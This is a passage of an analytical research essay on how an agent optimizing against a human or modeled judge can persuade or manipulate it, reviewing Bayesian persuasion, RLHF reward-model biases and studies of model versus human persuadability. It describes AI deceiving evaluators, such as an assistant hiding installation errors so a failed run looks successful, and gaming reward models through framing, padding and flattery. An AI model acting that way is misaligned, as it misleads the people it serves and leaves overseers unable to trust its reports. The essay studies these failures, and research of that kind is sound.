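*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a rational judge can be persuaded. In one example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the judge wants only to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The numbers in this example apply equally well to an agent that submits plans for approval.

The judge knows that 30 of every 100 plans are good and the other 70 are bad. It cares equally about approving good plans and rejecting bad ones, so it approves any plan that is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The agent wants every plan approved. It can't lie about results, but it can choose the test for each plan. The judge knows exactly how the test works and why the agent chose it.

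With no test, the judge rejects everything, since any given plan is probably bad. With a perfect test, it approves the 30 good plans. The agent does best with a test that every good plan passes and that three in seven of the bad plans also pass. Then 30 good plans and 30 bad ones pass, and a plan that has passed is good with probability

30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5,

which is just enough. (If the judge wanted slightly better than even odds, the agent would make the test slightly stricter.) The judge approves 60 percent of plans while knowing that 70 percent are bad.

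| Test | Plans approved | Bad plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge reasons correctly and its preferences never change, but it decides correctly no more often with the agent's test than without it. All the benefit of the information goes to the agent. More generally, if a share p of plans is good and the judge requires confidence t, higher than p, to approve a plan, the agent can get at most p/t of all plans approved. If 30 percent of plans are good, a judge who requires 75 percent confidence would approve at most 0.3/0.75, or 40 percent.

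The agent's gain depends on how the judge's beliefs determine the reward. Rational beliefs must average to the starting probability. In the example, the judge is 50 percent confident about 60 plans and certain that the other 40 are bad, for an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the judge reported its confidence as a rating and the agent's reward were the average rating, every test would earn 0.3, so the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them. The gain appears when someone turns confidence into a yes or a no, as a town council does when it votes on a plan.

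Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the agent does best by telling the judge nothing when its reward rises steeply at low confidence and flattens out at high confidence. Hibbard's function f, which favors the worst off to make the agent fair, has that general shape, so it could give the agent a reason to withhold information from the judge. If f is the square root and the rating is again the judge's confidence, the agent gets √0.3, or about 0.55, per plan from a judge who learns nothing, and 0.3 on average from one who is fully informed.

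The 60 percent result assumes that the agent commits to the test. It picks the test in advance, and the judge sees both the choice and the true result, whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow say that this assumption is strong but weaker than it looks. The agent may withhold a result, provided the judge can verify anything it does report, because a judge who knows that a test took place can treat silence as bad news. Medical research comes close to commitment, since the leading journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling any patients.

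An agent that can repeat a test in private and report only the best result has made no commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that such an agent can't do better than 60 percent against a rational judge who understands the situation. A judge who took each report at face value would be much easier to exploit, because the agent could rerun an unreliable test until the plan passed.

### Three plans and the condition for harm

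Persuasion does damage when it changes which outcome the agent brings about. Suppose the agent must choose one of three bus plans, which a resident rates from 0 to 10. Plan A adds evening buses and is worth 7 by the resident's initial preferences. Plan B spends the money on fresh paint and new screens at the stops, which look good in pictures, and is worth 4. Plan C closes half the stops and is worth 2.

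| Plan | True value | Highest rating from the original judge | Gain from framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

"Framing" here means every way of presenting a plan, including selection and argument. If the resident is a live judge, the agent can use the winter to change what they want until they rate plan C at 10. It will then choose C, which has a true value of 2. A fixed model of the original resident rates C at 3 at most, so the agent chooses B, which has a true value of 4 but can be presented well enough to score 8. If the judge saw only plain descriptions and rated each plan at its true value, the agent would choose A, which has a value of 7. Replacing the live judge with the fixed model recovers two of the five points lost with the live judge.

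To see exactly when this kind of harm occurs, write v for a plan's true value and g for its gain from framing, so that R = v + g. The agent chooses B over A when

v(B) + g(B) > v(A) + g(A),

which is the same as

g(B) − g(A) > v(A) − v(B).

The fixed model leads to the worse plan, B, when B's gain from framing exceeds A's by more than A's true value exceeds B's. That happens here, because B gains 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 more from framing and A's true value is only 7 − 4 = 3 higher.

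The effect of a judge's susceptibility on the choice therefore depends on how unevenly the gains from presentation fall across the plans. If good presentation added 4 points to every plan, the ranking would stay the same, so even a very susceptible judge would do the choice no harm. Greater susceptibility can even help. If the agent found a presentation of plan A that scored 8.1, it would choose A, although the resident would then be more open to persuasion than before.

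The condition also limits how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best one. If no plan can gain more than G points from framing, and the agent can always describe a plan plainly, so that no gain is negative, the loss is at most G points. In the example, G is 4 and the loss is 3. On the 100-point scale used by Hackenburg and colleagues, a plan that gained 13 points from framing would outrank any rival that gained none and was better by less than 13 points.

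All of this assumes that each plan has a true value that a plain description would reveal. DeKay's result casts some doubt on that, because if two complete descriptions of the same thing still lead to different choices, it is unclear which one is plain. Finding out whether framing has done harm then requires other evidence of what the plan is worth, such as what residents think of it after living with it for a year.

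Bad plans often have more to gain from presentation because they have more room to rise on the scale. Plan A can rise by at most 3 points, plan B by 6 and plan C by 8. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in people. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who started out fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those who already leaned toward it. The researchers say this may partly be because the second group had little room to move.

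But an honest agent can usually find more to say for a good plan. It's harder to write a persuasive and entirely true page about closing half the stops than about running evening buses. Good plans also have an advantage in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, where all of them pass the agent's test and fewer than half of the bad ones do. The judge's approval is still some evidence that a plan is good, because an approved plan has a 50 percent chance of being good, compared with 30 percent for a plan picked at random.

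## Why accuracy carries persuadability over to the model

In the three-plan example, the fixed model ranked fresh paint above evening buses because the resident would have preferred the paint after seeing the same pictures.

1. A person's rating of an outcome depends partly on the presentation.
2. An accurate model gives each presentation the rating that the person would give it.
3. So the model's rating of the outcome also depends on the presentation, and in the same way.

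The experiments on framing and argument support premise 1, and premise 2 is what accuracy means for a model of a judge. The conclusion holds however the model works inside, even if it doesn't follow arguments or believe anything. For example, a table listing every possible page with the resident's rating of it would be a perfectly accurate model, and an agent could raise its score by picking the page with the highest rating.

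### Allowing for error

Real models make mistakes, so the argument needs a version that tolerates them. Suppose the model's rating is within ε of the person's on every presentation. Take two true presentations of one outcome, m₁ and m₂, where the person rates m₁ higher. The person's susceptibility for this pair is S = J(m₁) − J(m₂), leaving out θ₀ because it stays the same. The model's susceptibility, Ŝ, is largest if the model overrates m₁ by ε and underrates m₂ by ε, and smallest if it does the reverse:

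Ŝ ≤ (J(m₁) + ε) − (J(m₂) − ε) = S + 2ε

Ŝ ≥ (J(m₁) − ε) − (J(m₂) + ε) = S − 2ε.

The resident rates plan B, the fresh paint, at 8 from its best presentation and 4 from a plain description, so S is 4. If the model is never off by more than half a point, its susceptibility is between 3 and 5. It would be 3 if the model rated the two presentations at 7.5 and 4.5, and 5 if it rated them at 8.5 and 3.5. A model that overrates both presentations by the same amount has exactly the resident's susceptibility, because the errors cancel.

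With a less accurate model, the range soon becomes too wide to be informative. If ε is 2, the model's susceptibility could be anything from 0 to 8, where 0 would mean that it gave both pages the same rating, such as 6. A very accurate model is guaranteed to make the wrong choice. Plan B's best presentation scores 8 with the resident and plan A's scores 7.5, so any model whose ratings are always less than a quarter of a point from the resident's will also put B first.

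### The person's error and the model's error

When a modeled judge rates a presentation too high, the excess has two parts. If v is the outcome's true value,

Ĵ(m) − v = [J(m) − v] + [Ĵ(m) − J(m)].

The first bracket is the person's error, which the model has copied, and the second is the model's error about the person. If the model scores plan B at 8.5, the score is 4.5 points too high, with 4 points from the resident's error and 0.5 from the model's. More data and a better model can reduce the 0.5 to zero, but they don't change the 4.

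Modeling the resident more accurately can even make the rating worse. A model that underestimated the effect of the pictures and gave plan B a 6 would be 2 points from the resident's rating and 2 points from the truth. If developers corrected the underestimate, the model would give an 8, which matches the resident's rating but is 4 points from the truth.

In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must work out what the person wants. He thinks the problem is still wide open, even though it assumes away every difficulty of prediction. He writes that a perfectly accurate model gets "exactly to human mimicry and no farther." To do better than the person, we also need to know which of their choices are mistakes. Judging models by their accuracy doesn't help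 us identify the mistakes, because an accurate model has to predict them too.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train an agent on a reward model. In their setting, people compare two runs of an agent but see only part of what happened, while the agent sees everything. If what happened fully determines what people see, then even with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns how good each run looks to them rather than how good it is.

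One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0, and the user believes that a log without errors means success four times in five. The user then values a clean log at

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

An assistant whose installation has failed gets 0 if it leaves the error visible and 8 if it hides the error. More comparisons help the reward model estimate the 8 more precisely, but they don't move the estimate any closer to 0. Lang and colleagues call this difference of 8 the overestimation error.

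They prove that when an agent trained this way does worse than the best it could do for the person, it is making its results look better than they are, or making a good impression in ways that harm the task, or both. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated the two failures with examples from his childhood in an interview with Daniel Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. When he was told to clean the house but wanted to play, he could sweep the dirt under the couch. He could also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would see him working, although this took longer and got in the way of the television.

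The proof covers what the judge can see of the agent's work. It leaves out agents that also report to the judge, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing. It also generously assumes that, apart from their beliefs about what they can't see, people's only fault is a certain kind of random noise in their choices.

Both kinds of error turn up in real reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies finding that human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and that a match with the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answers people prefer. A reward model that favors long and agreeable answers exactly as much as its raters do represents their preferences accurately. But the same review cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data, and that amplification does not come from the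 raters.

### Accuracy on average

The bound of 2ε requires the model to be close to the person on every presentation, which nobody can check. Developers measure accuracy on a sample of ordinary cases and report the average error, which can be small even when the model is very wrong about a rare case. A model that is 8 points off in one case out of 10,000 and exactly right in the rest has an average error of 0.0008 points. One can therefore object that a model with excellent test results might still be much more persuadable than the person, or much less, on the presentations an agent would choose.

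Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error guarantees that an agent trained on the reward model will do well by the true reward, provided every possible case has some chance of appearing in the data. But the allowable error is proportional to the probability of the rarest case, which is tiny in any realistic setting. For any fixed average error, there are realistic datasets under which the agent can do badly.

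In a post about the paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a reward model trained to penalize a chatbot for answering dangerous questions. Harmful answers can come in endless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain almost none in that style. The reward model could score such answers highly with almost no loss of average accuracy, and the chatbot might then learn to write them. This is a worst-case analysis. Fluri says that deep learning usually does better, and that it is unclear how many of the failures people see in practice come from this.

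So the objection is right about unusual presentations, but on ordinary ones average accuracy is enough to carry persuadability over. Let ē be the model's average error, and take pairs of presentations that are typical of the cases used to measure it. Averaging the same two lines of algebra over these pairs shows that the model's average susceptibility is within 2ē of the person's. If the person's ratings of two accounts of the same plan differ by an average of 4 points, a model with an average error of half a point must have an average susceptibility of at least 3 points. Framing, selective emphasis and long arguments are common in what people read and rate, so a model that did not predict their effects would do noticeably worse on an ordinary test.

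*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what happens when answers are slightly out of the ordinary. The experiment used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or technical jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, and the majority of three judges decided each pair. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges then evaluated the same pairs.

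The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases overall, but the rate varied widely by feature. Reward models disagreed with people only about 15 percent of the time on whether an answer was better as a list, so their strong preference for lists mostly matches a human one. They disagreed more than half the time on vague answers and jargon, mostly because of the models' own error. When one version flattered the user, people chose it about half the time, while the language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

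Models can also be less susceptible than people. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on math problems whose correct answers came in a short and a padded version. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer over a wrong one equally often with either version. One reward model did better when the correct answer was padded, while some of the most advanced ones had overcorrected and penalized the padding.

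These errors on unusual presentations make an agent's task harder only if the model underrates every such presentation. If it underrates nine and overrates one, an agent looking for a high rating can use the one it overrates.

Models of particular individuals may also not yet be accurate enough for the argument to apply to them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one evaluator's judgments and had them predict the evaluator's other judgments. The predictions beat random guessing, but they were not significantly better than always guessing the evaluator's most common label. That rule has a susceptibility of zero, because its reply is always the same. At this level of accuracy, we can infer very little from a good score about whether a model is persuadable. The argument starts to apply as models outperform such simple rules, which they can do only by responding to what the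 person responds to.

### First reactions and considered judgment

Someone might accept this argument but object that it concerns the wrong model. Developers could predict what the resident would say about the pictures of painted bus stops after a week of thought and a talk with the neighbors, rather than on first seeing them. Christiano's overseer Hugh considers each action at length, and the philosopher in Christiano's earlier proposal has centuries to think.

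The argument applies to whatever the developers choose to model, so J can now stand for the person's considered rating. If that rating still varies with the presentation, an accurate model of it varies too, with the same margin of 2ε. Careful thought may well reduce the resident's susceptibility, perhaps to 1 instead of 4, and the model's would then fall too. This is a real gain, and it is why several remedies rely on reflection. But the objection succeeds completely only if considered judgment doesn't depend on presentation at all.

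However long the resident thinks, at least some of the material to think about comes from the presentation. Emmons told Filan that a person who reasons perfectly from the available evidence can still be wrong about how good things are, because there may not be enough evidence. His extreme case is a robot that goes to work in a room with no camera. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the opposite case, a room full of cameras that the AI can tamper with, and notes that some futures look great on camera but are catastrophic. Thinking about the same footage for another week would not reveal the tampering.

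Lang and colleagues find that the problem disappears if the person reasons ideally and knows exactly how the agent behaves. The person's estimate of the agent's results is then right on average, even if they see nothing. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Someone who knew that much about the agent would hardly need to look at its work to rate it. Even then, the agent can gain if someone turns the estimate into a yes or a no, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example.

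Developers would also have trouble deciding what the model should predict. They can easily collect quick ratings but not ratings made after months of reflection, so they would have to extrapolate from the first to the second. That requires a theory of which reactions would survive reflection. Christiano doubts that the question of what a "perfect" human would do has a good answer. Human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for other purposes, and he expects that describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as describing all of their behavior. If developers use a crude theory instead, they cannot check the model against the person, because nobody has observed the considered judgments the model is supposed to match.

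### Good reasons and manipulation

A judge needs some susceptibility to be of any use. The sentence "Something about the bus network will change" is a true presentation of plans A, B and C. A judge that sees only this sentence must give it the same rating whichever plan it describes, say 5. A judge with zero susceptibility also gives every true presentation of the same plan the same rating. It therefore gives a 5 to plan A's full timetable of evening buses and to every true page about plans B and C, including the map of closed stops. So a judge that learns about outcomes only from presentations, and that no true presentation can move, can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

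This makes low susceptibility ambiguous in experiments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a language model's rulings as a legal judge depend on which of two other models argues each side. The score is the distance between an advocate's share of wins and one half, so if one advocate wins 70 of 100 cases, the judge scores 0.2. If the two advocates differ only in style, a judge that sees through empty rhetoric would score close to zero, but so would a judge that ignores arguments altogether.

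The useful question is then which influences on a judge are legitimate. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no agreed definition of manipulation, and organized the existing ones around four questions:

- Does the system's training reward it for influencing people (*incentives*)?
- Does it act as though it were planning for the effect on them (*intent*)?
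- Are they unaware of how it is trying to influence them (*covertness*)?
- Does it leave them worse off (*harm*)?

An agent that chooses presentations by their predicted ratings meets the first two conditions by design, because its reward depends on the rating and it compares pages by how much they are predicted to raise that rating. It also meets them when it picks the clearest page because the model predicts that the resident will like clarity. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation. Their counterexample is a system that chooses math exercises for students. The system's purpose is to change what students believe about math, so it would be useless if it didn't try.

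A presentation can be true and still be manipulative. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can talk about real recent crashes. Harm is hard to use as a test of manipulation because people disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs are harmful, and some apparent manipulation seems to do good. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases the number of donors, partly because changing a default takes effort.

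Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as the most important feature of manipulation. They call influence persuasion when people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion when people know about it but don't agree. Manipulation probably requires that people don't know. The more recent *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as an AI system covertly steering users' beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that it hides from them.

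*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that some manipulation is done openly. People often recognize a guilt trip and give in anyway. Like hidden influence, a guilt trip works in a way the person doesn't endorse. It isn't coercion, which normally means leaving someone with only one acceptable choice, and a page about buses can't do that to a resident. A definition for judges can therefore depend on whether the person accepts the influence. A presentation *manipulates* a person if it changes their rating through an influence that they don't accept, or wouldn't accept if they understood how it worked. It *legitimately persuades* them if they would accept the influence.

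By this definition, a clear map and evidence that evening buses help hospital staff get home are both legitimate persuasion. The story about plane crashes is manipulation if the friend would reject its influence after learning how rare crashes are. The definition applies to a modeled judge through the person it represents, so a page manipulates the model if it would manipulate the resident. The definition doesn't cover every problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge would presumably accept the test result as evidence, so the agent hasn't manipulated the judge, even though the judge gains nothing from the test.

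The definition depends on what people would accept if they understood the influence, so someone has to explain it to them, and that explanation can itself be slanted. Asking a modeled resident whether it minds how the agent chose the pictures predicts the real resident's answer, including how the wording of the question would sway it.

A model can't learn from ratings alone whether a good reason or manipulation produced them. If the resident gives one plan an 8 because of a good reason and another an 8 because of a pretty picture, the data contain two 8s, and an accurate model reproduces both. Removing the picture's effect means deliberately making the model less accurate, and the bound gives the minimum error this introduces. If the model's susceptibility is 1 and the resident's is 4, the model's rating must differ from the resident's by at least 1.5 points on at least one of the two pages.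 The model is a better judge if the 3 points it no longer responds to came from manipulation, but a worse one if they came from good reasons.

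## How closely current models respond to persuasion as people do

Researchers can test whether models of people inherit their persuadability by showing the same messages to the models and to people and comparing the responses. As before, S is people's susceptibility and Ŝ is the model's. The model *reproduces* a persuasive effect if Ŝ is close to S, *exaggerates* it if Ŝ is larger than S, and *misses* it if Ŝ is close to zero. If a message moves the model but not people, the model has *added* an effect, which is part of the model's own error.

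### Predicting the average effect of a message

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They had the language model GPT-4 answer in place of the participants. Each prompt described an invented respondent by details such as age, education and political party, and gave the message and question from one condition of the experiment. The predicted effect is the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. For example, if simulated residents rate a bus plan at 62 out of 100 on average after reading one page and 56 after reading another, the prediction is that the first page will raise ratings by 6 points more than the second.

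The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, so the predictions accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the real effects. The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 as *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. They were also strongly correlated with the results of studies that weren't public when its training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered those results.

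But the predicted effects were too large. The economist Steve Bickley says in a commentary on the study that they were around twice the real size. People who forecast experiments also overestimate effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz.

A modeled judge that doubled every effect of framing would still rank two pages about the same plan correctly, but it could put the wrong plan first. Suppose plan A is worth 7 and gains 0.5 from framing, while plan B is worth 4 and gains 2.5. The resident would rate them at 7.5 and 6.5, and so would still choose the better plan despite the framing. The model would rate them at 8 and 9, so its exaggeration would lead an agent that it scores to choose plan B.

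A correlation across 70 experiments on different subjects also doesn't show how well a model can choose between messages with the same aim, which is what an agent would use it for. Megastudies are a closer test, because each one compares many interventions on the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

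Researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. An agent with a model of a human judge would similarly pick the pages about bus plans that were most effective at persuading the judge.

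*Can AI replace human subjects?* reports a test of GPT-4 as the participant in 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interaction effects, in which one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a headline about closed transit stops might worry passengers but not drivers. Most of the effects GPT-4 reproduced were larger than the originals, and the original effect fell within the model's margin of error less than a fifth of the time.

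Training on people's actual responses helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and their strongest model came 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's answers in studies it had not seen. But a model can match the overall distribution of answers and still get the effect of a message wrong, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states. If residents rate the bus timetable at 0.8 after one page and 0.5 after the other, a model that gives 0.65 after both gets the average right but shows no effect of which page was read.

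### Predicting one person

Averages over hundreds of people hide individual errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that represents one resident needs to predict that resident's responses accurately. "Digital twin" is researchers' term for a language model that answers as a specific person.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people with their digital twins, each a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal data.

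An earlier project, which built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, reported 85 percent accuracy on a standard social survey. That figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people gave the same answer 80 percent of the time when asked again, and the twins matched 68 percent of their answers, the score would be 68/80, or 85 percent. A twin can score well partly by giving common answers, so a high score is weak evidence that it can distinguish one person from another. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) still reported that twins did not replicate the views of the people they modeled.

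*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measured how people changed their minds, while the results above concern people's answers in general. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, they then read three Reddit comments and gave their view again. Six language models each received the same comments, along with the participant's demographics, personality scores and starting view, and predicted the new view on a five-point scale.

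Five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction, but their average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 of a point on a scale where "agree" and "strongly agree" are one point apart. Newer and more capable models weren't always better. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, had the smallest average error, and GPT-5.2 did no better than the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

The models also moved more often than people did, but less far. In a hypothetical example, a page might move two out of ten residents by two points each, while the model predicts that it moves five of them by one point each. The average movement is similar, at 0.4 and 0.5 points, but the model overestimates the number of people influenced by three. An agent could get small, reliable gains from such a model with pages that don't move most real readers.

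None of the models could predict which comments people would find convincing. Participants disagreed, and one person's first choice was another's last, but the models tended to rank the same comments high or low for everyone. Giving the models a participant's demographics and personality made no consistent difference. The participant's starting view mattered far more, and without it all six models failed to predict people's final views. In the notation used earlier, developers can't expect a good estimate of J(m; θ₀) from a model that has to guess θ₀.

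Pohl and colleagues also warn of *simulation drift*. In a simulation with several rounds, each round starts from the opinions the model produced in the last one, so the simulated opinions become less realistic even if they were realistic at first. The same could happen to a modeled resident who reads a two-hundred-page report in stages.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight language models on data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Each model played the person who wrote the post and judged whether each reply had changed their view. The models were right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing, and GPT-5.5 did best. Some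 of the errors may come from the data, since a person who never read a reply couldn't award it a delta.

The eight models differed greatly in how easily they were persuaded. Half of the replies had changed someone's mind, while GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of all the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent. All eight became harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues asked them to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster. How easily a modeled judge is persuaded therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of model and prompt, whatever the person is like.

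Chen and colleagues also compared which features of a reply were associated with a change of mind. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that replies with more of that feature were more persuasive, after controlling for the other measured features.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 | Reproduced |
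| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 | Reproduced |
| Words not found in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 | Reversed |
| Confident wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (no reliable effect) | Missing |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (no reliable effect) | 0.90 | Added |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that groups of persuaders who made more checkable factual claims tended to be more persuasive. The effect of length fits this finding, since a longer reply has room for more claims. An agent that writes long pages with plenty of links would score well with these models, and length and links also work on people. But it would score lower with the models for raising something the resident hadn't considered, which tends to persuade real readers. These are correlations, and longer replies may also have contained better arguments.

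The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. This result is less certain than those in the table because only about 1 percent of the replies relied on emotion alone.

### Framing effects that models miss

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the twins behaved more like the rational decision-makers of economic theory than like people. They failed to reproduce several framing effects and several sunk-cost effects, in which money already spent influences a decision it shouldn't affect. They also avoided a common mistake in guessing. If a light is red 70 percent of the time, people tend to guess red about 70 percent of the time, which makes them right in 58 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The twins always picked the likelier answer, which in this example would be right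 in 70 percent of cases.

Irrelevant numbers tend to pull people's estimates toward them, but they had little effect on the twins when the twins could recall the true answer, as with a question about the number of African countries. The paper suggests that developers may have trained such intuitive errors out of language models by rewarding correct and coherent answers.

A twin that misses a framing effect is harder to persuade because it models the person less accurately. It may also be easier to persuade outside the laboratory. Well-known framing problems appear in many textbooks, and a model that has learned the approved answer to one of them may still respond to an unfamiliar frame, such as one on a page about bus stops.

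These missing effects seem to conflict with GPT-4's exaggerated predictions in survey experiments. The models may overreact to messages that offer a reason and underreact to changes in wording that don't affect the substance, which would explain both results. But the studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast could have other causes.

### Style biases in reward models

A bias in a reward model may come from the people whose choices trained it or from the training itself. The rewritten pairs of answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used can distinguish these two sources. An accurate model would score the exaggerated version higher as often as people choose it, and any excess over that rate comes from the training.

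| Exaggerated feature | Chosen by people | Chosen by reward models | Added by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| List format | about 90% | 89.5% | about 0 points |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 26 points |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 27 points |

The reward models' preference for lists came from their training data. The models disagreed with the majority of raters 15 percent of the time, close to the average individual rater's rate of about 19 percent.

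People mostly rejected the padded and jargon-filled answers, while the reward models accepted them much more often. The training data helps explain why the models accepted jargon. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. But when answers were rewritten to differ only in jargon, people chose the version with jargon only about a fifth of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that in ordinary answers such features often occur together with other, uncontrolled ones. For instance, raters may have liked the detail in technical answers, and the models may have learned to reward the terminology instead.

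Flattery is a harder case. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite earlier work on models that agree with whatever the user believes, including *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). They suggest that reward models could learn this habit if raters preferred agreeable answers. In their own test, reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The two disagreed in about 41 percent of cases, while two judges picking at random would disagree in 50 percent. The reward models matched people's overall rate, which looks like an inherited bias, but they had learned little about when people choose flattery. The language models acting as judges chose flattery more often than people did.

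With only 100 pairs for each feature, all of them answers to single questions in English, differences of a few points mean little. The gaps for length and jargon are much larger.

### Manipulation in live conversations

All these comparisons use fixed messages. In a conversation, the persuader can adapt to what the person says, which makes it harder to put a person and a model through the same test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

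Participants first rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Afterward, participants rated the belief again and chose whether to act on it, in one task by committing money. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition, they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The control group's cards also favored one side, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided reading.

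The model changed people's beliefs and behavior. The results differed by topic and country, so a modeled judge that responds realistically to arguments about health in Britain may not do so for arguments about finance in India.

Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it swayed people. This limits what researchers can learn from synthetic dialogues, in which a language model plays the user. They can count manipulative techniques in these dialogues and compare the counts with those from real ones if the instructions and topics match, but the counts don't show whether a person would have given in. They could ask the simulated user whether it was persuaded, but its answer is evidence about people only if it changes its mind as people do, and the tests by Pohl and Chen and their colleagues give little reason to assume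 that. Akbulut and colleagues likewise consider tests on simulated users limited by how realistic the simulation is.

To compare models with people directly, researchers could give a model of each participant the recorded conversation and the participant's starting belief, then have it predict the final belief on the same scale. This would still test the model on a conversation that the real person had helped to steer. A simulated user who gave different replies would have heard different arguments.

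### Which effects carry over

The evidence supports a different answer for each kind of persuasive effect.

| In current models | Persuasive effects |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | Which messages work better on average; length and links in arguments; list format |
| Exaggerated | The size of average effects in GPT-4's predictions; how often people change their minds at all; flattery, when language models act as judges |
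| Missing or reversed | Several framing and sunk-cost effects; confident wording; new content; which message convinces which person |
| Added | Acceptance of padding and jargon in reward models |

An agent could easily use the reproduced effects, since it can quickly write at length, cite sources and format a page. The missing effects may not stay missing, because they are prediction errors, and developers who train models on more human responses are trying to remove such errors. If they succeed, padding and jargon will help an agent less, but the models will respond to framing more as people do.

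## Persuasion found on a model and tested on people

The comparisons so far used messages that researchers or Reddit users had written. An agent rewarded by a modeled judge would search for its own messages, and could end up far from the cases on which developers had checked the model. Researchers can study how such a search affects people by running it on a model and showing people the results. An input *transfers* if it has the same effect on real people as on the model it was optimized against.

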